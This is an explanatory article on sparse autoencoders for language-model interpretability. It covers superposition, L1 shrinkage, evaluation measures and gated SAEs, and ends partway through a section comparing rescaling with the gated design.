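# TopK, gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders

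## What a sparse autoencoder is and how the standard one is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to make that activity readable. At each layer, a language model turns each token it reads (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The SAE approximates this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The standard SAE is trained with an L1 penalty, which keeps the sum short but also makes its terms too small. Three designs introduced in 2024, the gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, modify the standard SAE to remove this side effect.

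### Why single neurons are hard to read

A unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of the activation vector, are sometimes monosemantic. Some neurons in image models, for example, detect only curves. More often, a neuron is polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated concepts, so its activity is weak evidence of what the network is representing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

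The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations and stores more concepts than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in a network small enough to inspect. They trained it to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged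 as a pentagon. Large networks have room for far more concepts because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The drawback is interference. Reading along one concept's direction also picks up part of any other active concept whose direction overlaps with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. If only one is active, its effect along each of the other two directions is negative, so replacing negative numbers with zero recovers the original exactly. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as if none were active, so no decoder can recover the original.

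Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could store its concepts at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, and every neuron would still respond to a mix of concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which hardly more than one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this using a single on/off neuron and four concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron responds to only one concept and about 0.69 if it responds to two, so training favours the mixed neuron. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real trained model.

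The case for SAEs doesn't depend entirely on the answer. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an accurate, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the model did some of its computation in another form.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations really are sums of a few overlapping directions, the task is to find the directions from the activations alone. Mathematicians knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning long before language models. Two papers from autumn 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the SAE the usual tool for it. In the form that became standard, an SAE has one hidden layer and computes two things:

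f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The encoder subtracts a learned offset, b_dec, from x, multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, and adds a second offset, b_enc. This gives one number for each hidden unit, called its pre-activation. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives f, the list of values of the hidden units, or latents. (Many papers call latents "features", and use the same word for the concepts that they may represent.) The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's decoder direction, which is a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_dec back. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary.

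The number of latents, called the width, is usually much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The other term in the loss is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values times a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

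As an example, suppose the three decoder directions in the plane are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, with b_dec = (0.5, 0.5), every entry of b_enc equal to −0.1, and λ = 0.1. The input is x = (2.5, 0.7).

- Subtracting b_dec leaves (2.0, 0.2).
- Multiplying by the encoder's rows and adding b_enc gives pre-activations of about 1.9, −0.93 and −1.27.
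- ReLU turns these into f = (1.9, 0, 0), so one latent is active.
- The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (2.4, 0.5).
- The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, and the loss is 0.24.

The autoencoder reconstructs an input made of two active concepts less accurately. Suppose that, after the subtraction, the vector is 2d₁ + 2d₂, or about (1, 1.73). The overlap between the directions reduces both pre-activations to 0.9, less than half the true value of 2, and the reconstruction error rises to 1.21. Fitting three directions into two dimensions is an extreme case, but it shows why the method needs few concepts to be active at a time.

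An encoder trained separately from the decoder can do somewhat better than one that copies the dictionary. Cunningham's group used the decoder's transpose as the encoder matrix. Bricken and colleagues let the two matrices differ, and found that where several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder rows tilted away from each other, which reduced the crosstalk. Even so, one matrix multiplication and a ReLU are a weak way to find the best sparse combination of latents, and stronger methods search for it step by step. Bricken's group preferred the weaker method partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger one might extract concepts that the model itself cannot access.

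The results were good enough to start a line of research. One latent in their 4,096-latent SAE responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its value is above 5. No single neuron in the model does anything similar. One of the paper's authors, working blind, rated the interpretability of only 162 neurons and latents on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it stood for. The median score for latents, which he rated one band of activation strength at a time, was 12. Cunningham and colleagues got a similar result with an automatic score on a multi-layer model, though the SAEs' advantage over other methods had nearly vanished by the final layer.

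### Why the penalty is L1

Researchers want to keep the *number* of active latents on an input, called L0, small. In the example with x = (2.5, 0.7), L0 is 1. Adding L0 itself to the loss would seem natural.

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, cannot minimize L0 directly. At every step it computes how the loss would change if each weight moved very slightly, and it adjusts the weights accordingly. But a slight movement almost never changes L0. If the active latent falls from 1.9 to 1.89, the count is still 1, and it stays at 1 until the latent reaches 0, when the count jumps to 0. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent has no slope to follow toward a lower count.

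The L1 penalty does have a slope. Lowering an active latent's value by 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.01λ, whether the value starts at 1.9 or at 0.02, so the penalty pushes every active latent towards zero equally hard. Latents that contribute little to the reconstruction switch off. Those that contribute a lot stay active, because switching them off would raise the reconstruction error by more than it would lower the penalty. But the penalty still pushes their values down, which causes shrinkage, the underestimation of active latents' values.

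An SAE could also lower its L1 penalty without becoming any sparser, if the scale of its weights is unconstrained. In the same example, suppose we halve the encoder's weights and its offset b_enc, and double the decoder directions. The active latent now has the value 0.95 and the direction (2, 0). Their product is still (1.9, 0), so the reconstruction is identical. There is still one active latent, but the penalty has fallen from 0.19 to 0.095. Each repetition halves the penalty again, bringing it closer to zero.

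The standard fix is to hold every decoder direction at length 1 throughout training, so that a latent's value is always the distance the reconstruction moves along that direction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative from a team at Anthropic, which multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction before adding it to the penalty. In the rescaled example this gives 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, the same as before, so rescaling doesn't lower the penalty and the directions can have any length.

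### Measuring the result

Sparsity is the easy part to measure. Papers report the average L0 over many inputs, although L0 doesn't work as a training signal.

One of two common measures of accuracy is the normalised error, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation vector. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the baseline. A single SAE gives one L0 and one error, and training several with different values of λ traces out a sparsity-fidelity curve. Papers compare these curves because almost any SAE can look accurate if it is allowed to use enough latents.

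The other measure, loss recovered, tests whether the reconstruction keeps what the language model needs. The researcher runs the model, swaps the activation vector at the chosen layer for the SAE's reconstruction, and lets the model carry on. Its next-token predictions get worse, and the question is by how much:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

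"Loss with zeros" comes from zero ablation, which replaces the vector with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for their 4,096-latent SAE and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents.

These percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing out a layer can damage a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros. The score is 95%. If the baseline were some milder damage that raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would score 80%. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report that their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only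 about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Some papers ablate to the average activation instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores from the two baselines are not comparable.

Even a sound measure of reconstruction accuracy is a limited guide to whether an SAE is useful. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a latent for every possible vector. Such an SAE would score best on both sparsity and fidelity but would explain nothing.

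### Dead latents

Wide SAEs also tend to waste much of their width, because many latents stop activating during training and most of these never start again. If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, the ReLU always sets its value to zero, and small changes to its weights leave it at zero. The reconstruction error and the penalty then have zero gradient with respect to those weights, so gradient descent does not change them.

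Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. The window has to be long because healthy latents can also activate rarely. In Bricken and colleagues' work, latents typically activated on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of the OpenAI runs. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 12 million were alive at the end. Dead latents waste computing time and make the reconstruction worse. They can also make a comparison between two SAEs of equal width misleading if one has far more of them.

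### The parts that can change

*Jumping Ahead* gives a general form that covers the standard SAE and most of its successors. The encoder applies an activation function σ to the pre-activations, which determines which latents are active and what values they take. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty S on those values. In the standard SAE, σ is ReLU and S is the L1 norm.

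## Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The amount of shrinkage follows from the loss in a few lines. Suppose that an input contains a single concept, which lies exactly along one latent's decoder direction, and that this direction has length 1. Call the concept's true value a and the latent's value f. The reconstruction error is then (a − f)², and the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression with respect to f is λ − 2(a − f). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is at

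f = a − λ/2

If a is smaller than λ/2, the formula gives a negative number. A ReLU can't output one, so the best available value is 0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a = 1 and λ = 1, where the loss is lowest at f = 1/2. At f = 1 the reconstruction is perfect, but the penalty makes the loss 1. At f = 1/2 the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5, so the loss is 0.75. Training therefore moves the SAE away from a perfect reconstruction it could produce.

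With a smaller λ of 0.2, every active value loses 0.1. That is 2% of a value of 5 but 20% of a value of 0.5, and a concept with a true value of 0.08 drops to zero. Shrinking the latents that stay active does not lower L0, but λ controls both this shrinkage and the level below which latents switch off. A researcher who wants to remove spurious activations of up to 0.5 needs λ = 1, which also subtracts 0.5 from every latent that should be active.

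If several latents are active and their directions are at right angles, the penalty shrinks each activation by λ/2. For two active latents whose directions have inner product ρ, the loss is lowest when each activation shrinks by λ/(2(1 + ρ)). Directions 120° apart have ρ = −0.5, so each activation shrinks by λ, twice as much as it would alone.

Statisticians know this bias from the Lasso, a regression method that limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) shows that when the predictors are uncorrelated, the Lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Best-subset selection, an older method, keeps the coefficients above a cutoff at full size and sets the rest to zero. On data from prostate cancer patients, both methods selected the same three predictors out of eight. Best-subset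 selection gave them coefficients of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.28, while the Lasso gave them 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16. The coefficients shrank by different amounts because these predictors are correlated. An SAE without shrinkage would behave more like best-subset selection.

### Measuring shrinkage in a trained SAE

In a real language model nobody knows the true values, so researchers must detect shrinkage indirectly. The simplest way is to compare the lengths of the reconstruction and the input. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) did this for SAEs with 2,048 latents, trained on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In the first five layers the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the inputs. In the last layer the figure was over 99%.

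These ratios overstate the problem, because an imperfect reconstruction is usually shorter than its input even without a penalty. Take the input (4, 3) and an SAE with a single latent whose direction is (1, 0). Its best reconstruction is (4, 0), which has length 4, while the input has length 5. The ratio is 0.8 even though the latent's value is exactly right, because the SAE lacks a second latent to reconstruct the other coordinate.

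Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a different measure, the relative reconstruction bias γ. They look for the single factor that, applied to all of an SAE's reconstructions, would make the average squared error as small as possible, and define γ as 1 divided by that factor. If the best factor is 1.25, the reconstructions are too small and γ is 0.8. If no rescaling helps, γ is 1. Setting the slope of the error to zero gives

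γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x · x̂]

where E stands for the average over inputs and x · x̂ is the inner product of the input and its reconstruction. In the example, (4, 0) gives 16/16 = 1, so there is no shrinkage. If an L1 penalty with λ = 1 lowers the latent to 3.5, γ becomes 12.25/14 = 0.875, which is 3.5 divided by 4.

The paper originally gave a different formula for γ, the square root of E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²). When a = 1 and λ = 1, it gives 0.58 instead of the correct 0.5. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, pointed out the error. The correction barely changed the paper's findings, since the two formulas agree when γ is 1. On a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for standard SAEs and fell further as λ rose, as the derivation predicts, while gated SAEs stayed close to 1.

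γ has a blind spot of its own, because it is one number for the whole SAE and large values dominate it. Suppose that half the inputs contain a concept with value 5 and half a concept with value 0.5, and that λ is 0.2. γ is then about 0.98, although the weaker concept has lost a fifth of its value.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests for shrinkage more directly, using SAEs trained on a toy network that compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions. Bal fixed which latents were active on each input and searched for the values that would reconstruct it best. In the L1-trained SAE, the values rose by 22.5% on average, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE with about the same L0 but no L1 penalty, the values changed by only 0.05%.

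### Rescaling the latents after training

Since the penalty makes the values too small, one repair is to train with it and then make the values larger. Wright and Sharkey tried this first. They added a learned scale for each latent between the encoder and decoder of their finished Pythia SAEs, then trained the scales for reconstruction alone on 100 million tokens. They kept the encoder fixed, so the same latents were active and L0 did not change.

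Training only the scales reduced the squared error by 6% on average. It also removed 16% of the rise in perplexity caused by putting an SAE's reconstruction into the model. Perplexity expresses a language model's prediction loss as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing between. When Wright and Sharkey also trained the decoder's directions and offset, these reductions grew to 9% and 24%. Continuing the original training for the same number of tokens achieved almost nothing, so the gains came from the repair.

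However, most of the increase in perplexity remained after the repair. Wright and Sharkey measured a perplexity of about 38 for the unmodified model, 94 with the first layer's SAE in place, and 79 after the fuller version of the repair. In the first five layers, the lengths of the reconstructions rose to between 92% and 98% of those of the inputs. Some of the remaining gap is probably the harmless kind that γ excludes, which would mean that true shrinkage in these layers was nearer 7% to 9% than the 11% to 16% implied by the original ratios.

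The large contrast with Bal's 91% may come partly from the method, since Bal chose the best value for every latent on every input, while Wright and Sharkey used one scale per latent. A single scale also can't correct all of a latent's values. With λ = 0.2, a latent whose true values range from 0.5 to 5 outputs 0.4 to 4.9, so the lowest value needs multiplying by 1.25 and the highest by 1.02. A commenter on *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* asked why Wright and Sharkey didn't just add the missing constant back.

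The Pythia results suggest that adding a constant wouldn't be quite right either. In the one-latent derivation, how much a latent shrinks doesn't depend on how often its concept occurs. Wright and Sharkey checked this in the fifth layer by comparing the latents' learned scales with their strength and frequency. Weak latents got larger scales, as expected (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of strength). But frequent latents also got larger scales (a correlation of 0.79), and the link with frequency persisted when they measured the amount added instead of the scale. They don't explain this link.

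They also describe a cause of low activations that is unrelated to the penalty, called regression dilution. In a regression, noise in a predictor lowers its estimated coefficient. An encoder picks up noise from other concepts whose directions overlap with a latent's, and a lower value is a better estimate when the reading is noisy. Fine-tuning the decoder for reconstruction therefore can't remove this effect.

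When Wright and Sharkey also retrained the encoder without a penalty, many more latents became active and the sparsity was lost. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' main objection to the approach is that the L1 penalty shaped the encoder and the dictionary throughout the original training, so a later adjustment can undo only part of its effect. Their test with frozen directions, discussed with the gated SAE, supports this.

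### Changing only the penalty

The alternative is to avoid the shrinkage during training by replacing the L1 penalty with something else. If the penalty on a latent's value is some smooth function P(f), the same derivation as before gives

f = a − P′(f)/2

where P′(f) is the penalty's slope at f. An active latent loses half the slope of the penalty at its own value. L1 has the same slope, λ, everywhere. To reduce shrinkage, a penalty has to be steep near zero, where it decides whether a latent is active, and flat further out.

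Weighting the L1 penalty by decoder length doesn't prevent shrinkage. The penalty still rises by λ for each unit of distance that a latent moves the reconstruction, so the latent's contribution still falls short by λ/2. *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, calls this penalty the most important change to the team's training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With the full new method, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the team could train SAEs with millions of latents. After training, the team rescales every decoder direction to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to match. The same note lists shrinkage as something still to improve.

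Two months earlier, the team had tried a penalty that does flatten out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February describes a penalty of the form

P(f) = (A/B) tanh(Bf)

Tanh is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. The constant A sets the slope at zero, and B sets how soon the curve levels off. With A = 0.2 and B = 1, a latent with a true value of 0.5 loses about 0.08, but one with a true value of 5 loses less than 0.0001.

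The tanh SAEs did better on the usual measures, recovering more of the language model's loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to high-frequency latents, some of them active on more than 10% of tokens. Adjusting A and B over a wide range didn't help, and neither did small changes to the architecture. One idea was that L1 helps by penalising latents even when they are strongly active. If the simplest version of this idea were right, a strong enough tanh penalty should also have removed the high-frequency latents, but it didn't. The team gave up on the tanh penalty.

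Anthropic's team partly changed its mind in June, after testing TopK and gated SAEs. *Circuits Updates* (2024) for that month reports that these also had more high-frequency latents than standard SAEs, so such latents seem to be a common result of reducing shrinkage. Many of them were uninterpretable at high L0, but they didn't seem to be a problem at low L0. The team concluded from these other designs, rather than from new tanh runs, that the tanh result "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for wide and very sparse SAEs. By January 2025 the tanh penalty was back in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a recipe that combines it with the JumpReLU activation function and with weighting by decoder length.

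*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) introduced p-annealing, another method, which flattens the penalty gradually during training. It penalises the sum of the latents' values, each raised to a power p. Training starts at p = 1, which is the L1 penalty, and p then falls towards 0. At p = 0.1, a latent with value 0.5 adds 0.93 to the sum and one with value 5 adds 1.17, so the penalty is close to a count of active latents. p has to fall slowly because SAEs that started with a low p tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The researchers also had to keep adjusting λ, since the same λ gives a much weaker penalty as p falls. p-annealing doesn't solve the problem of dead latents. When *Aligned Training* (2026) tested it on Pythia-160M, only about 73% of 4,096 latents were still alive.

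One statistical remedy for the Lasso's bias is the adaptive Lasso, which penalises a coefficient less if a first estimate of it is large. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted it to SAEs. They keep a running average of each latent's value and lower its L1 weight as that average rises, so the penalty nearly vanishes for latents that are consistently active. They also add a small penalty on the squared values to make training more stable. This second penalty brings back a little shrinkage of a different kind, lowering every value by the same percentage, and it slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy in their simplest synthetic test.

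The running average is a bigger concern because it depends on how often a latent is active as well as how strongly it activates. A latent that reaches a value of 5 on one token in 100,000 averages only 0.00005, so it gets a heavy penalty and shrinks more than it would under plain L1. In a wide SAE, many of the latents that researchers most want to study are about that rare.

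## Gated sparse autoencoders: separate steps for detecting and measuring

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the gated SAE in April 2024. They observed that a standard encoder detects a latent as active if its value is above zero, and uses the same value to estimate how strongly the latent's concept is present. Detection needs a sparsity penalty to keep too many latents from being active, but the penalty is unnecessary for estimation and biases the result. The gated encoder therefore handles detection and estimation in separate steps, and applies the L1 penalty only to detection.

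### The gate and the magnitude path

For each latent, the encoder computes two pre-activations from the same input:

π_gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

π_mag = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

The gate is a step function of π_gate, equal to 1 if π_gate is positive and 0 otherwise. The magnitude path applies a ReLU to π_mag. The latent's value f is the product of the two, so it equals ReLU(π_mag) if π_gate is positive and 0 otherwise. The decoder is the same as in a standard SAE.

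Two separate encoder matrices would increase the number of parameters in the whole SAE by 50%. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive one matrix from the other:

W_mag = exp(r_mag) × W_gate

Here r_mag holds one learned number per latent, and the exponential of that number multiplies the latent's row of W_gate. The exponential is always positive, so both paths project the input onto the same direction and differ only in scale and offset. Because the paths share W_gate, a gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than a standard SAE, the r_mag entry and the second offset. For activations of length 512, that is 1,027 parameters per latent instead of 1,025.

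The second offset removes the conflict described earlier between silencing spurious activations and measuring genuine ones accurately. If interference reaches 0.5, a standard latent needs an offset of −0.5 to filter it out, so it outputs 1.5 for a concept whose true value is 2. A gated latent with b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0 filters out the same interference and outputs 2.

### The gate as a threshold

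With shared weights, the gate is equivalent to a threshold on the magnitude path. Take a single latent, and let p be the projection of the input onto its row of W_gate (after subtracting b_dec). The gate is open when

p + b_gate > 0

Multiplying by exp(r_mag), which is positive, and then adding b_mag to both sides gives

exp(r_mag) × p + b_mag > b_mag − exp(r_mag) × b_gate

The left-hand side is π_mag. The latent is therefore active when π_mag exceeds the threshold

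θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) × b_gate

The latent's value is π_mag when π_mag is above θ, and 0 otherwise. If θ is negative, the ReLU sets the cutoff at 0 instead. This activation function is called JumpReLU, and a later design trains its threshold directly.

Suppose that exp(r_mag) = 1.2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0. Then θ = 0 − 1.2 × (−0.5) = 0.6.

- A projection of 0.4 gives π_mag = 0.48, which is below 0.6, so the latent's value is 0. The gate agrees, since 0.4 − 0.5 is negative.
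- A projection of 1 gives π_mag = 1.2, which is above 0.6, so the latent's value is 1.2.

As the projection rises past 0.5, the value jumps from 0 to 0.6. If b_mag were −0.6, θ would be 0 and the jump would disappear. The latent would then be an ordinary ReLU latent, and a projection of 1 would give only 0.6.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy example to show why the jump could help. When a concept is absent, interference from other concepts makes its latent's reading vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When the concept is present, the reading varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU outputs the amount by which the reading exceeds its threshold. With a threshold of 0, the latent is active on half of the inputs that lack the concept. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16%, but a reading of 2 now comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects that reading but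 distorts others, since 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. A latent with a separate threshold can switch on at 1 and still output the full reading. The researchers offer this example as intuition and note that they haven't tested it on real activations.

The jump also has drawbacks. Integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much a latent affects a model's output, adds up slopes along a path between two activation vectors. A step from 0 to 0.6 contributes no slope, so the method can miss its effect. Language models also contain no step functions, so a more flexible encoder might fit patterns that the model doesn't use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no sign of this on held-out text, but they didn't test whether the latents correspond to variables that play a causal role in the model.

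### The three-part loss

A gated SAE can't be trained by simply adding a penalty on the gate's output to the reconstruction error. The gate is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and neither term gives it any gradient. Training on L0 fails for the same reason.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to ReLU(π_gate), the positive part of the gate's pre-activation, which has a nonzero gradient whenever the pre-activation is positive. This penalty isn't enough on its own, because it only pushes the gate's pre-activations down, and no gradient from the reconstruction error passes through the step to push them back up. Training could reduce the penalty to zero by closing every gate.

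The third term supplies the missing push. It feeds ReLU(π_gate) to the decoder as if these were the latents' values, and measures how well they reconstruct the input. The full loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ × (sum of ReLU(π_gate)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate))‖²

The second and third terms together are the standard SAE's loss, with W_gate as the encoder matrix. The gate therefore learns to detect concepts as a standard SAE does, and its pre-activations shrink in the same way. For a single concept with a true value of 1 and λ = 1, ReLU(π_gate) settles at 0.5. This shrinkage is harmless because the gate uses only the sign of π_gate, which is still positive. No penalty applies to the magnitude path's output, so that path can output 1 and make the main reconstruction error zero.

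"Frozen" means that the third term uses a copy of the decoder that it cannot change, so only the main reconstruction error trains the decoder. Otherwise the decoder would have to work with both the full-size values from the magnitude path and the shrunken values from the gate.

Detection and estimation are not fully separate, because the two paths share the same encoder directions. W_gate receives gradients from the main reconstruction error through the magnitude path and from the L1 penalty through the gate. The penalty can therefore still influence the encoder's directions, although it has no direct effect on the dictionary, r_mag or b_mag.

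Computing the third term requires running the decoder a second time, which increases the compute for each training step by 50%. Total training time usually increases by much less, because much of it is spent running the language model or loading its saved activations. The third term isn't needed after training, so a gated SAE then takes about as much compute to run as a standard one of the same width.

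### Comparison with the standard SAE

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both designs on three language models: GELU-1L, which has one layer, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models they covered nine layers in total and three sites in each layer: the outputs of the layer's two components, the attention and MLP blocks, and the residual stream, the running total to which both blocks add their outputs. To compensate for the extra compute needed to train the gated design, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents, usually 196,608 compared with 131,072. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the paper, adds that the gated design's lead is larger when both have the same width.

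At many sites, the gated SAE needed about half as many active latents to recover the same share of the loss. These pairs from the published results have nearly equal loss recovered and roughly similar shares of live latents:

| Model, layer and site | L0, standard | L0, gated | Loss recovered, standard | Loss recovered, gated | γ, standard | γ, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, 20, residual stream | 46.4 | 15.6 | 97.95% | 97.70% | 0.874 | 0.997 |
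| Gemma-7B, 20, MLP output | 56.8 | 24.4 | 87.23% | 87.81% | 0.894 | 1.004 |
| Gemma-7B, 20, attention output | 97.3 | 55.2 | 92.52% | 92.72% | 0.878 | 0.994 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 12, MLP output | 77.8 | 35.0 | 81.95% | 81.33% | 0.932 | 1.011 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 12, attention output | 75.0 | 27.1 | 72.84% | 73.09% | 0.848 | 0.987 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 4, residual stream | 79.1 | 49.0 | 99.27% | 99.37% | 0.983 | 0.998 |

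The first row looks less impressive when measured by the model's prediction loss. Gemma-7B has a loss of 2.54 on its own, 2.89 with the standard SAE in place and 2.94 with the gated one. Another gated SAE at that site, with an L0 of 28, gave a loss of 2.79, so it was both sparser and more accurate than the standard SAE. Zero ablation is a lenient baseline for both designs, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that ablating to the mean instead would only relabel the vertical axis of their plots. The ranking of the two designs at a site would stay the same.

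Dead latents are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the residual stream at Gemma's layer 6, a gated SAE recovered 97.8% of the loss with an L0 of 4.3, while a standard SAE needed an L0 of 25.4 to recover 97.9%. But 98% of the gated SAE's latents were alive, against 39% of the standard SAE's. It isn't clear how much of that difference in live latents is due to the gated design. The researchers used different learning rates for the two designs on the two larger models, and they found few patterns in which runs lost their latents. They also report one exception to the gated SAE's advantage among the MLP and residual stream sites in Gemma.

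The gated design also removes shrinkage in the two larger models. The measure of reconstruction bias, γ, was near 1 for gated SAEs, while it was usually well below 1 for standard SAEs with few dead latents. Both designs had outliers on Gemma, with γ as high as 2.2 for a standard SAE and 2.6 for a gated one, which means that the reconstructions were far too large. Although gated SAEs were more accurate, blinded raters found the latents of the two designs similarly interpretable.

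### Changing one part at a time

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained variants of the design on GELU-1L to find out which parts matter. Giving the two paths completely separate matrices made the results slightly worse, even though it makes the encoder more flexible. Sharing weights therefore saves parameters without reducing accuracy. Removing r_mag, so that the paths differ only in their offsets, also made the results slightly worse.

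Letting the third term of the loss change the decoder was also harmful. This supports the idea that L1 should affect only the parameters that detect concepts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a study of models that play board games, also uses the frozen copy of the decoder in its gated SAEs.

By contrast, when Anthropic's team tested the design in June 2024, its gated SAEs were clearly better than its standard ones only after the team unfroze the decoder copy. With the copy frozen, the decoder directions kept getting shorter during training and r_mag kept growing.

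The difference probably comes from the penalty. The original gated SAE holds every decoder direction at length 1, while Anthropic's gated SAEs let the lengths vary and used the length-weighted penalty Anthropic had introduced in April. If a direction's length halves and exp(r_mag) doubles, the main reconstruction doesn't change but the penalty halves. The gate's own reconstruction gets worse, because its values now multiply a shorter direction. That error can lengthen the direction again only if the gate's reconstruction uses the trainable decoder instead of a frozen copy.

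Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in their later work on JumpReLU, where they also trained a gated SAE with the length-weighted penalty and unfroze the decoder. This version gave a similar trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and it removed the need for resampling, which periodically resets dead latents so that they can start learning again. Whether to freeze the decoder therefore seems to depend on the penalty.

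### How much of the gain comes from removing shrinkage

A gated SAE could be more accurate only because its latent activations are the right size. Anthropic's team raised this concern about all methods that fix shrinkage, since they might greatly reduce the reconstruction error without changing the underlying dictionary. In that case, rescaling the latents of a trained standard SAE would work just as well.

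Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on GELU-1L with a method they call "rescale and shift". They took standard SAEs of the same width as the gated ones, froze all their weights, then added r_mag and b_mag and trained only those. The result has the same architecture as a gated SAE, but its encoder and decoder directions and its choice of active latents come from ordinary L1 training. This method can correct more than the learned scales that Wright and Sharkey used, because the shift can add back a constant amount that the penalty removed.

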